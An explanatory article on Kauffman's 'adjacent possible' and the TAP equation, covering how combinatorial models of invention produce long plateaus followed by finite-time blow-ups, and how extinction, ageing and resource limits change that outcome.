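# The adjacent possible and mathematical models of explosive technological growth by combination

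## The adjacent possible and the idea that inventions are combinations

The adjacent possible is the set of things that do not yet exist but are one step away from what exists now. The term comes from the American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who defined it for molecules and then extended it to species, goods and technologies. In technology, the step is usually to combine existing things into a new one, which can then be used in further combinations. A larger stock of things allows many more combinations, so the process can reinforce itself. Several researchers have modeled this process with equations, some of which produce a plateau, a very long period of slow growth, followed by a sudden explosion. They offer this as an explanation of why humans had only a small set of stone tools for most of their history and then, quite late, built machines all over the world.

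### Kauffman's definition

Kauffman came to the idea through the origin of life. In 1971, as Kauffman (2000) recalls in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology*, he asked whether a mixture of proteins could reproduce itself without DNA or any other template. Protein A might join two fragments into a copy of protein B, while B joins two other fragments into a copy of A, so that the pair reproduces itself even though neither protein copies itself. His preliminary answer was that self-reproducing networks appear spontaneously once a random mixture contains enough different kinds of molecule. In the late 1990s he had computer models of this but no laboratory experiment. His answer relies on the fact that if any two molecules can react with each other, the number of reactions grows roughly as the square of the number of molecules, so reactions soon outnumber molecules. The same arithmetic recurs throughout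 the literature on technology.

The definition of the adjacent possible needs only a set and a rule for making new members. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, starts with a box that holds 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which he calls the "actual". The adjacent possible is every kind of molecule that is not in the box but could be produced by a single reaction among the molecules that are. In *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of his book *Investigations* (2000), he applies the same rule to all the organic molecules on or near the Earth and describes how the adjacent possible changes. When a new molecule forms, it joins the actual. Reactions that need it as an ingredient can then happen, so their products are now one step away instead of two.

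A toy chemistry shows how fast the adjacent possible can grow. Suppose the only molecules are the letters a and b, and the only reaction joins two molecules end to end. The adjacent possible is then aa, ab, ba and bb. It does not yet include abab, which takes two steps to make. Once the four products have been added, the set has six members, and all 24 strings of three or four letters are one step away. Adding those brings the set to 30 members, with another 480 strings adjacent to it. Real chemistry is far more restrictive, and a real system need not make everything it could, but each round of novelty still tends to open up more possibilities than the round before.

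After one sentence on molecules, Kauffman (2004), in *Kauffman's Law*, extends the definition to technology by adding only "And so too for technology." Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, list what the wider definition covers: ideas, linguistic structures, genomes, artifacts, and anything else that can arise from what exists by a small modification or a recombination. The definition doesn't depend on two further claims Kauffman makes. He conjectures that biospheres and economies expand into the adjacent possible about as fast as they can sustain, and in *The Adjacent Possible* (2003) he doubts that anyone could list future innovations ahead of time.

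Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) use spaceflight as their example in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. They point out that neither the Space Shuttle nor the International Space Station could arise before rocketry, and they place both in the adjacent possible of the early 20th century, when the American engineer Robert Goddard was still trying to invent rocketry. This usage is much looser than the chemical definition, under which only the rocket was adjacent. The station was many steps away because it also needed guidance computers, solar panels, docking equipment and much else that nobody had yet made.

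The looseness is hard to avoid because technology has no natural unit for "one step", as chemistry does in the reaction. Modellers have to choose one. They usually count items, which may be goods, tools, ideas or species, and treat one step as one combination, meaning a set of existing items that someone puts together in an attempt to make a new one. Some inventions fit this badly. In *The Persistently Innovative Econosphere*, another chapter of *Investigations*, Kauffman mentions engineers working on a tractor who realised that the engine block could itself serve as the chassis. They found a second use for a part they already had instead of adding another.

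### Ogburn and Schumpeter

The idea that inventions are combinations is much older than Kauffman's term. In 1911 the economist Joseph Schumpeter described economic development as the carrying out of new combinations of productive means, including new markets and new forms of organisation as well as new goods. The American sociologist William Ogburn applied the idea to invention in *Social Change* (1922). The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, written by Otis Dudley Duncan in 1959, summarises his argument that inventions are mainly recombinations or modifications of existing elements of culture. Ogburn attributed the acceleration of technology to the accumulated stock of earlier inventions, since inborn mental ability hardly changes over the relevant period. His evidence was that different people often make the same invention independently at about the same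 time, as one would expect if inventions arrive when their ingredients are available. An early review, *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, also noted a feature of the theory close to the adjacent possible, which is that a single invention can set off a spurt by making many later ones possible.

Ogburn reasoned that the number of possible new combinations increases with the stock of inventions, and concluded that the stock tends to grow exponentially. The premise is sound, but the conclusion does not quite follow. Growth is exponential when the number of new inventions per year is proportional to the stock, but the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the stock does.

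### Counting combinations

Each of n items can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Counting combinations of every size gives 2ⁿ subsets, because each of the n items can be either in or out.

| Items (n) | Pairs | Subsets of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

Tripling the stock from 10 to 30 items multiplies the number of pairs by a little under ten and the number of subsets by about a million. Adding a thirty-first item creates 30 new pairs, one with each existing item, but doubles the number of subsets, because each old subset can be kept as it is or combined with the new item.

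The 2ⁿ subsets include the empty set, from which nothing can be built, and the n subsets that contain one item. Steel and colleagues leave out the empty set but keep the single items, which allows for a new tool made by altering an old one. Counting subsets also ignores how the parts are put together. The same wood, cord and stone can be combined in many ways, most of them worthless, but they count as one candidate. In the toy chemistry above, by contrast, ab and ba were different molecules. So 2ⁿ is a convenient count that grows very fast, but it is not really the number of things that n parts could become.

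### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How a stock grows over time depends on how the rate of additions varies with its size. If x is the size of the stock, dx/dt is the rate at which it grows. If dx/dt is constant, growth is linear, and the stock gains the same amount in every period. If dx/dt = x, growth is exponential, and x(t) = x(0)eᵗ, where x(0) is the starting size and e is about 2.718. The stock then doubles every 0.69 or so units of time and eventually exceeds any limit, but it is finite at any given time.

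Now let dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from the start to time t gives

1/x(0) − 1/x(t) = t, and so x(t) = x(0) / (1 − x(0)t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/x(0), where the solution goes to infinity. This point is called the blow-up. The growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with the stock and the stock approaches infinity at a finite time. With x(0) = 1, the stock reaches 2 at time 1/2, 4 at time 3/4 and 8 at time 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before time 1.

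The curve rises slowly for most of its course. The next table shows three stocks that start with 10 items and initially grow by 1 percent per period. The linear stock keeps adding a tenth of an item per period, the exponential stock keeps growing at 1 percent, and the hyperbolic stock's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
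| 50 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 90 | 19 | 25 | 100 |
| 99 | 20 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 99.9 | 20 | 27 | 10,000 |

Halfway to the blow-up, an observer with slightly noisy records could hardly tell the three apart. Nearly all the growth occurs in the last tenth of the time, and the same equation produces both the plateau and the explosion.

Combining items in pairs is enough to produce this behaviour. For large n the number of pairs is close to n²/2, so if a fixed share of pairs yields a new item in each period, the stock grows by the square law. Steel and colleagues prove that in a random process where new items arise only from single existing items, the stock can grow without limit but never reaches infinity in finite time. If combinations of two or more items can also produce new ones, the stock reaches infinity in finite time unless losses wipe it out first. The TAP equation, the central model of this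 literature, sums over combinations of every size and so rises even more steeply.

The number of tools never becomes infinite, so a blow-up date is best read as the latest time by which at least one of the equation's assumptions must have failed. The assumption most likely to fail is that a fixed share of combinations keeps succeeding.

### Possible, tried and useful

"The number of combinations" can mean the number that are possible, the number that anyone tries, or the number that turn out to be useful. People often conflate these numbers when they argue about combinatorial growth, even though they can differ enormously.

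Proteins are the extreme case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 units long. Chemists can make any one of them. Kauffman compared that number with a very generous estimate of how many could have formed since the Big Bang. He assumed that all 10⁸⁰ particles in the known universe had interacted in pairs, regardless of distance, once every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), which gives about 10¹⁹³ interactions. Even if each interaction had produced a different protein, making them all once would take 10⁶⁷ times the age of the universe.

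Kauffman's *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* describes a laboratory search that gives figures for all three quantities. By 1990 George Smith, a biologist at the University of Missouri, was looking for chains of six amino acids that would bind to a particular antibody. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible chains. Smith inserted random DNA into viruses so that each virus carried a different chain on its coat, which gave him a library of about 20 million. When he exposed the library to the antibody, 19 different chains bound to it, so roughly one in a million of those he tried were useful. If the 44 million he did not try were no different, some forty of them would also have bound. "Useful" here means able to bind to this particular antibody, and a different antibody would have bound to other chains.

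Smith could test millions of candidates at once because they were all of one kind and a single wash removed the failures. Few inventors can test this way. Suppose a workshop has a testing capacity of 1,000 combinations a day, meaning it can build and judge that many. With 10 items, it can test every subset in about a day. With 20 items it needs almost three years, and with 30 items about 2,900 years. Well before it has 30 items, its output of new items depends on how many tests it runs and how well it chooses them, and hardly at all on how many subsets remain untested. If its testing capacity and hit rate stay constant, its stock of items grows linearly.

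Steel and colleagues' model uses a single coefficient for each size of combination to cover both how easy it is to find useful combinations and how easy it is to test them. The coefficients shrink as combinations get larger, but not as the stock of items grows. For that to hold in a real economy, either the number of tests has to grow as fast as the number of possible combinations, or inventors have to get steadily better at skipping the useless ones.

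## How the TAP equation turns combinations into an explosion

The TAP equation (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible") works out how many items there will be next period from the number of combinations that today's items allow. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used an early form of it to explain the Industrial Revolution. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, studied its mathematics more closely. They write it as

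Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), where i runs from 2 to Mₜ.

Mₜ is the number of items in period t. The extinction rate μ is the share of items lost per period, so the first term is the number of items that survive. In all the cases below, μ is zero. The second term is the number of new items. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of different combinations of i items, and the success coefficient αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield a new item in one period. The Σ adds up the new items from pairs, triples and so on, up to the single combination that contains every item.

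Suppose there are four items, and the coefficients are 0.1 for pairs, 0.01 for triples and 0.001 for sets of four. Four items form six pairs, four triples and one set of four, so the equation adds 0.6 + 0.04 + 0.001 items, and the next period starts with 4.641. The fraction is awkward because items come in whole numbers, and you can't choose three things out of 4.641. Cortês and colleagues handle this with a standard formula that extends C(M, i) to fractional M. Steel and colleagues avoid it by replacing the equation with a random process that adds whole items.

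### Versions of the sum

"The TAP equation" refers to a family of equations that differ in the smallest and largest combinations they count and in how fast the coefficients fall.

| Version | Smallest combination | Largest combination | Success coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppl and colleagues | 1 item | 4 items | P/(6i)², with P about 0.0006 |
| Steel and colleagues, theorems | 1 item | all items | any; in their main example 0.01ⁱ |
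| Steel and colleagues, simulations | 1 item | 4 items | 0.01ⁱ |
| Cortês and colleagues | 2 items | all items | constant, or falling by a fixed factor per added item |

A "combination" of one item represents a modification of that item. Koppl and colleagues give the example of American axes, which makers kept improving in the 17th and 18th centuries, and contrast it with the airplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Cortês and colleagues leave single items out of their main version to avoid counting existing items twice. Including them with the same coefficient as other combinations hardly changes the results. If single-item changes are much more common than combinations, exponential growth replaces the plateau.

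The upper limit can matter much more. Steel and colleagues introduced theirs because the numbers soon become too large to simulate, and in their example it has little effect. They start with 10 items, which produce 0.1 new items per unit of time by modification and only about 0.005 by combination, so about 96 percent of the new items at the start come from modifying a single item. In the version by Koppl and colleagues, combinations produce most of the new goods. One of their runs starts with 50 goods, which form 230,300 sets of four, and those sets supply about 85 percent of the new goods. There are also 2,118,760 sets of five. If the same formula for the coefficients continued to five, these sets would add about five times as many goods as all the smaller combinations together. The cut-off at four is therefore a strong assumption, and the only reason they give for it is practice.

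### Two items and a coefficient of 1

In the simplest case every combination of two or more items succeeds in every period. With M items there are 2ᴹ subsets, and leaving out the empty set and the M single items gives 2ᴹ − M − 1 combinations. Adding these to the M items already there gives

Mₜ₊₁ = 2ᴹ − 1, where M is the present number Mₜ.

Two items allow one pair, which makes a third item. Three items form three pairs and one triple, which bring the total to 7. Seven items allow 120 combinations, which bring the total to 127. In the next period the total is 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 10³⁸. One period later it is 2 raised to that power, which is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

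There is no plateau here, because one appears only when the coefficient is small. Cortês and colleagues ran the equation with the same constant coefficient for combinations of every size and counted the steps until the number of items passed 10 billion.

| Items at the start | Success coefficient | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 20 |

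Nearly all of the 7,800 steps are spent accumulating the first few items. The third item takes about 5,100 steps, the fourth about 1,500, the fifth 600 and the sixth 270. Growth from six items to the explosion takes the remaining 240 or so. Someone watching the first 7,000 steps would see only two new items and might reasonably conclude that innovation is rare.

Dividing the coefficient by 100 makes the plateau almost exactly 100 times longer and otherwise leaves the curve unchanged. The coefficient and the length of a step are interchangeable until just before the blow-up, so a coefficient of 0.0001 per year describes nearly the same history as 0.01 per century. The equation therefore doesn't predict how long a plateau should last, because the length depends on the chosen coefficient. A plateau of the right length is not by itself evidence for the model.

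### Why the waits add up to a finite time

The explosion follows because each new item more than doubles the number of possible combinations. Every existing combination remains and can also be extended with the new item, which doubles the count, and the new item forms a pair with each existing item. As the number of items grows from two to six, the number of combinations of two or more items goes 1, 4, 11, 26, 57.

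A fixed share of combinations succeeds in each step, and each new item more than doubles the number of combinations, so each wait for a new item is less than half the one before. If there are two items at the start and the coefficient is 0.0001, the first wait is 10,000 steps. The second is less than 5,000, the third less than 2,500, and so on. The waits add up to less than 10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 + … = 20,000 steps, so infinitely many items would arrive in a finite time.

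Cortês and colleagues estimate the blow-up time as twice the first wait, which is too high here for two reasons. First, each new item more than doubles the number of combinations, especially at the start. With the true numbers, the waits are 10,000, 2,500, 909, 385 and so on, which add up to about 14,100 steps. Second, the equation allows fractions of items, which shortens the time further, to 7,800 steps. After several thousand steps there are, say, 2.7 items, and these already yield more combinations than two items do, as if people could build with a tool that is only 70 percent invented.

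### Making larger combinations harder

A constant coefficient means that a set of 40 things is as likely to give something useful as a pair, which is hard to believe. Cortês and colleagues therefore also tried coefficients that fall by a factor of *a* with every added item. In the runs below, 1/*a* of pairs succeed in each period, as do 1/*a*² of triples, 1/*a*³ of sets of four, and so on.

| Factor a | Steps to blow-up from 2 items | Steps to blow-up from 10 items |
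|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 5 |
| 100 | 144 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1,392 | 216 |

The plateau gets longer roughly in proportion to a, but the explosion still happens. The halving argument no longer applies, because adding the new item to a combination reduces its chance of success to 1/a of what it was. As long as there are far fewer than a items, nearly all successful combinations are pairs, and the eleventh item raises the number of pairs only from 45 to 55. The waits therefore shrink slowly, but still fast enough to have a finite total, because they are proportional to 1 divided by the number of pairs, and the series 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + … sums to 2.

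Pairs account for almost the whole plateau. If only pairs worked, the smooth version of the equation, starting from two items with a = 1,000, would blow up after 2,000 × ln 2 steps, or about 1,386. The full equation takes 1,392 steps, and the small difference arises because it moves in discrete steps. Triples and larger sets become important only once there are hundreds of items, when the blow-up is already close. A record that shows a long plateau and a sudden rise would therefore fit even if inventors never combined more than two things at a time.

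### The random version

Real inventions arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals. In Steel and colleagues' model, each combination of i items has a probability αᵢδ of producing a new item in any very short interval δ. With n items, the total rate at which new ones arrive is

λ(n) = Σ αᵢ C(n, i), where i runs from 1 to n.

The expected wait for the next item is 1/λ(n), and the stock then moves up to n + 1. The time to explosion, T, is the sum of all these waits, so without losses its expected value is

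E[T] = 1/λ(M₀) + 1/λ(M₀ + 1) + 1/λ(M₀ + 2) + …,

where M₀ is the starting number. The waits are independent of one another, so their variances add up as well, and the variance of T is the sum of the terms 1/λ(n)². Steel and colleagues prove that both sums are finite if combinations of at least one size above one can succeed and the process can get started at all. They also point out that the case with pairs alone, starting from two items, has long been familiar in population genetics. Read backwards, it describes how the ancestral lines of many copies of a gene merge, two at a time, until a single ancestor is left. With a coefficient of 1 the expected time is 2, and half of that is the wait for the first new item.

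In their main example, Steel and colleagues start with 10 items and use coefficients of 0.01 for single items, 0.0001 for pairs and so on, which simplifies the rate to 1.01ⁿ − 1. The formula gives a mean time to explosion of 241.73. Growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those time units, and going from 100 to infinity takes only another 47. The standard deviation is about 27.8. Steel and colleagues print 12.26, which can't be right, because the waits for the first two new items alone add about 166 to the variance, and 12.26² is only 150. To check the formula, they simulated the random process ten times in discrete steps, with combinations of at most four items and with 5,000 items counted as infinity. The mean was about 250. They attribute the slight delay partly to the missing larger combinations, which is plausible because those would have sped up the late stages. The standard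 deviation of the runs was 11.17, close to the printed figure but far below 27.8. Ten runs are few for measuring a spread, but chance alone would rarely produce one so narrow.

The timing in this example is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 11.5 percent of the mean, but predictability depends on the starting point. For two initial items and a constant coefficient of 0.0001, the same theorem gives a mean of about 14,100 steps and a standard deviation of about 10,400, because most of the wait is for one rare first success. The deterministic equation's figure of 7,800 steps is then a poor guide even to the average. Under the same rules, a society with very few tools might wait a very long time or hardly at all.

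The theorem has a converse for a related random process, in which each research idea changes the rate at which the next one arrives. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that this process is certain to explode if the expected waits between ideas have a finite sum, and cannot explode if they don't. This explains why modification alone never explodes. If every item produces improved versions at the same rate, the expected wait with n items is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows past any limit.

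### Steps and continuous time

The random process can reach infinity in finite time because its waits can become arbitrarily short. The step-by-step equation can't, even though its numbers become enormous sooner. Once there are many items, each step puts the previous total into an exponent, producing a tower of exponents that gains a level every period. But each step still adds a finite sum of finite terms, so the total is finite after any number of steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that no rule that advances in steps can reach infinity at a given step, however steeply the increments grow. The halving argument fails once the expected wait falls below one step, because it depends on each new item being usable immediately to make the next. In the step equation, items made during one period can't be combined until the next.

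To get a continuous version, one makes the steps shorter and reduces the coefficients in proportion. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, do this for a constant coefficient α and no losses. The rate of growth becomes roughly α2ᴹ, and the solution can be written as

M(t) = M₀ − log₂(1 − t/t*),

where the blow-up date t* equals 1/(α × ln 2 × 2ᴹ), with M here standing for the starting number M₀. The formula implies a very odd history. Each time the remaining time halves, the stock gains just one item. A world that starts with 10 items has 11 at the halfway point and about 20 when 99.9 percent of the time has passed. By then a stock that grew by the square law would have gone from 10 to 10,000. To reach even 1,000 items, the remaining time has to shrink to about 10⁻²⁹⁸ of the original.

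With equal coefficients for all sizes, the stock goes from a few dozen items to infinity almost immediately, and no economy has ever grown like that. A modeller who wants a rise that lasts for centuries needs a cut-off on combination size or steeply falling coefficients. With the cut-off at four, growth is still explosive but can be plotted on a graph. It eventually follows the fourth power of the stock, so the time left before the stock becomes infinite shrinks by a factor of 1,000 with each tenfold increase.

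Whether the TAP equation implies a "singularity" depends on whether its steps represent a real minimum time for making an invention and putting it to use. If they do, there is no date at which growth blows up. If the steps are only a mathematical convenience, the continuous version is the better description, and it has a blow-up date. Ord's exact condition is that infinitely many rounds of improvement must fit into a finite time, which requires the time per round to fall quickly towards zero. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, but rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, however much each round adds. Li and colleagues likewise find that a fixed delay before improvements take effect rules out a blow-up in their models.

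*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) gives the equation in discrete steps but states that the process has a pole, a point near which a function grows like an inverse whole-number power of the distance to that point. The discrete form has no such point. In the continuous form the stock does go to infinity, but as a logarithm, so the point where it does so is not a pole.

A model that goes from 127 items to 10³⁸ in a single step describes the world no better than one that reaches infinity, but the distinction matters more when people read dates off fitted curves. Bellina and colleagues fitted the continuous equation to two published lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation, and got a singularity around 2058 from one list and 2016 from the other. When they continued the first list with a step-by-step version instead, they got dates of about 2045 and 2065 for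 the next two milestones, the second of which falls after the supposed singularity. They add that such dates depend on when the data were collected. Charlemagne would have placed the singularity 300 years ahead using the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon would have placed it only 30 years ahead.

### What the equation assumes

The explosion depends on a few assumptions that the notation makes easy to overlook.

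- People try every combination in every period, or at least a constant share of them, even when there are billions. The equation has no term for the number of inventors or for their testing capacity.

- The success coefficients never change. Koppl and colleagues state this openly, and the economist Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, considers it the model's central mistake, because success surely varies with laws, funding, scientific knowledge and the persistence of individual inventors. Koppl and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They grant that rulers who seize inventions lower the chance of success, but reply that even a very low chance leads to takeoff in the end. Mathematically they are right as long as the chance stays above some positive minimum, since the waits then still have a finite sum. Diamond's objection does hold for the date and the place of a takeoff, which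 the equation leaves open. The more dangerous possibility for the model is a success rate that keeps falling as the stock grows, because then the sum of the waits may no longer be finite.

- All items are alike. A bone needle counts for as much as a computer, and any item can combine with any other. Cortês and colleagues themselves note how badly this suits some cases: dogs evolve by mutation and by breeding with other dogs, and never by merging their genome with that of a coffee bean they have chewed.

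- The same combination can succeed again and again. In the run that starts with two items, the first pair produces the third item and then produces another "new" item from the same two parts in every later period. For a coefficient of 1, Cortês and colleagues remove the duplicates, and the sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is hardly any calmer. For smaller coefficients there is no simple correction, because one would have to keep track of which combinations had already worked. Repetition matters most for modifications. If each item could inspire only one improved version, every success would use up one unimproved item and add another, so the number still open to improvement would stay constant. Growth by modification, which supplies most of the early novelty in Steel and colleagues' example, would then be linear instead of exponential.

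## Losses, ageing and limited resources in the explosive models

In the examples so far, nothing goes out of use. In reality, people forget techniques, and new inventions displace old ones, as cars displaced carriages and harness shops. These losses can delay a blow-up, but whether they can prevent one depends on how fast they rise as the stock of items grows.

### The critical extinction rate

In the TAP equation, a stock of M items loses μM of them per period. If all sizes of combination have the same success coefficient α, the stock also gains α(2ᴹ − M − 1) new items. Setting losses equal to gains gives the critical extinction rate:

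critical μ = α(2ᴹ − M − 1)/M.

With two items and a coefficient of 0.01, the gain is 0.01 items per period, so the critical loss rate is 0.005. The stock shrinks to nothing if the loss rate is higher than this and eventually explodes if it is lower. With ten items and the same coefficient, the gain is just over ten items per period, so even losing the entire old stock every period wouldn't stop the growth.

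The balance at the critical rate is unstable because the loss per item stays the same while the gain per item rises with the stock. At an extinction rate of 0.01, for example, a stock of two items shrinks towards zero, but a stock of three gains 0.04 items per period and loses only 0.03. Cortês and colleagues tested how long they could make the plateau last by bringing the extinction rate close to the critical value, starting with two items and a coefficient of 0.01.

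| Extinction rate | Distance below the critical rate | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85 |
| 0.001 | 80% | 94 |
| 0.004 | 20% | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 2% | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 0.2% | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 0.02% | 686 |

Extinction is a poor explanation for a long plateau because the extinction rate would have to be extremely precise. Near the critical rate, a small surplus above the balance point grows by about 1.3 percent per step, or tenfold in 182 steps. Each further decimal place of precision in the rate therefore lengthens the plateau by only about 180 steps, and a plateau of 7,000 steps would require a rate that is right to about 40 decimal places. Reducing the success coefficient to 0.0001 gives a plateau of that length without any tuning.

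The equation removes a fixed share of items per period, no matter how many new ones arrive. Displacement, as with the carriages, depends on the number of new arrivals, but it doesn't necessarily prevent an explosion either. If each new item displaced half an old one on average, the blow-up would take twice as long. The stock would stop growing only if each new item displaced at least one old item.

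### Dying out or exploding

Chance matters more when there are few items. Steel and colleagues prove that their random process, in which items appear and disappear one at a time, is certain either to lose all its items or to explode, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite. This is because a small stock always has some chance of losing everything within the next unit of time, while a stock above a certain size has some chance of exploding within that time, since gains then far outpace losses. The process therefore has at least some fixed chance of ending in every unit of time, so it must eventually end. The theorem holds even if the extinction rate varies over time, as long as it stays below some fixed limit. A finite expected time can be very long, so the theorem doesn't rule out a plateau of a million years.

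Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations with an extinction rate of 0.01, using the same 10 starting items and coefficients as in their example without losses. Seven runs exploded and three died out. At the start, gains exceeded losses by less than 5 percent, so the standard formula for such processes gives a 49 percent chance of dying out. They observed that explosion soon follows once there are about 100 items and that until then "it could go either way". By the same formula, however, the chance of dying out is already below 4 percent at 30 items. Lowering the extinction rate also reduces this chance steeply. At half the rate, an upper bound given by Steel and colleagues puts the chance of dying out from 10 items at no more than one in a thousand.

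Some models outside this family allow a lasting balance. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, describes one by Lee and colleagues in which firms or species move through a space of possible innovations. One front advances into the adjacent possible, while another removes outdated possibilities, which the researchers call "exnovation". The outcomes include runaway growth, collapse and a delicate balance between the two fronts.

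### Exponential growth that ends without warning

Cortês and colleagues also studied the two-scale TAP equation, in which people modify single items much more often than they combine them. It adds a term α₁M for these modifications. Extinction is also proportional to M, so only the difference α₁ − μ matters. If the difference is positive, the stock grows exponentially until combinations take over.

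In one example, modification increases the stock by 1 percent per step, and one in a million combinations succeeds per step. With 10 items, combinations supply only about 1 percent of the new ones, and with 14 items about a tenth. Combinations and modifications supply about equal numbers of new items when the stock reaches around 17, near step 210. About ten steps later the stock exceeds 1,000 items, and one step after that the number of items has hundreds of digits.

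The first 150 steps follow an almost perfect exponential curve, which an equation without combinations would fit just as well. A smooth exponential record is therefore no evidence for or against a coming blow-up. It does limit how large the coefficient for combinations can be, and the limit tightens very quickly as the stock grows. If growth were still a steady 1 percent at 100 items, the coefficient would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰. With a stock of thousands of items, smooth exponential growth would practically rule out this version of the equation.

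The lack of warning also depends on giving combinations of all sizes the same coefficient, so that their number doubles with every new item. If only pairs can succeed, the growth rate rises linearly with the stock. When the stock is half the size at which pairs overtake modifications, the growth rate is already 50 percent above its initial level, and a good record would show the increase.

### When old inventions drop out of use

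An invention can stop contributing to new ones without disappearing. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models this by giving each invention a weight that falls with age. An invention's age is the number of inventions made since, instead of the number of years, so inventions age faster when innovation speeds up.

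In one version the weight falls as a power of age. An invention that is j inventions old has a weight of 1/jᵞ, where γ (gamma) sets the speed of ageing. With γ = 0.5, an invention followed by 10,000 others counts for a hundredth as much as the newest. For γ below 1, the combined weight of N inventions grows in proportion to N raised to the power 1 − γ. If each new invention needs k earlier ones, the rate of invention is proportional to that combined weight multiplied by itself k times, or N raised to the power k(1 − γ). The number of inventions reaches infinity in finite time if this exponent is greater than 1, which gives the condition

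k > 1/(1 − γ).

When each invention combines two earlier ones, growth is explosive only if γ is below 0.5. At 0.5 growth is exponential, and at 0.6 the number of inventions grows roughly as the fifth power of time. When each invention needs three earlier ones, growth stays explosive under faster ageing, as long as γ is below two-thirds.

In the other version, the weight falls exponentially with age, and there is no blow-up for any k. The combined weight cannot exceed 1/γ, so the rate of invention levels off and the total grows linearly. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of inventions that nobody combines any more a "black hole".

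Early growth in this version still looks hyperbolic. The main example starts with 5,000 inventions and a γ of 2 in a million, and a hyperbola fitted to the early years would reach infinity at time 250. At that time the model has only about 144,000 inventions. The rate of invention keeps rising for a while and then settles at 200,000 per unit of time.

Ageing can prevent a blow-up where extinction can't because Solé and colleagues measure an invention's age by how many inventions have followed it. Extinction removes a fixed share of the stock per period, which becomes negligible when thousands of new items arrive in that period. Under exponential ageing, those same arrivals push older inventions out of use. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether a burst of invention makes earlier inventions less useful as ingredients. For computer chips it probably does. Screws and wheels have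 remained useful ingredients through millions of later inventions, which fits slow power-law ageing better.

### Rediscoveries and used-up materials

The TAP equation counts repeat successes as new items. To test whether it explodes only for this reason, Villani and Serra (2023) simulated a world like the toy chemistry of a's and b's, except that strings can also split in two (*Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*). They started with all 14 strings of up to three letters, ran one random reaction at a time, and counted a product only if it had never appeared before.

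The number of strings still grew explosively and closely followed an equation with at most two parents per item. No single exponential curve fitted the whole run. For growth by pairs alone, plotting 1 divided by the number of items distinguishes hyperbolic from exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date, while exponential growth gives a curve that flattens out without reaching zero. Villani and Serra used a related test that also allows for items with one parent, and found no flattening.

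Rediscoveries have so little effect because there are so many untried pairs. A thousand strings form a million ordered pairs, and at most about a thousand of those pairs were needed to produce the existing strings. The simulation does not test whether useful combinations run out, because every new string counts as an item even if it is useless.

When Villani and Serra let reactions use up the strings that took part, as in real chemistry, the number of different strings instead rose to a limit and fluctuated around it, even though new letters kept entering from outside. This limit applies to molecules more than to designs, because building a motorcycle uses up one engine but leaves the idea of an engine available for other combinations.

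### Growth that needs resources

Building and testing inventions takes materials, energy and labour, even if the ideas behind them aren't used up. Bellina and colleagues point out that simple combinatorial equations leave out these external limits and so can't predict when growth will slow. The date at which such an equation blows up doesn't predict when a shortage will occur.

Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, puts a ceiling into the equation. The variable x is the stock as a fraction of the most that the world can support, and it grows at the rate

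dx/dt = ax(1 − x)[(1 + αx)ⁿ − 1].

The bracket represents combinations, n sets how many sizes of combination count, and the factor 1 − x stops growth at the ceiling. The curve has a long slow start, a steep rise and then a second plateau. The combination term moves the point of fastest growth to two-thirds of the ceiling or beyond, so most of the rise is over before growth begins to slow. Andrecut incorrectly places this point at half the ceiling, where it falls in the ordinary logistic curve used for populations.

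In a second version, making items uses up a resource that renews itself, and both items and resources decay. Andrecut varied only the renewal rate. At 0.2, the stock of items rises steeply and stays high. At 0.1, it goes through repeated booms and busts, much as predators multiply until they run short of prey. At 0.075, it collapses after a brief rise. This version also has a critical stock. With these settings, a stock below about 2 percent of the ceiling dies out even when resources are plentiful, because it yields too few combinations to replace the items that decay.

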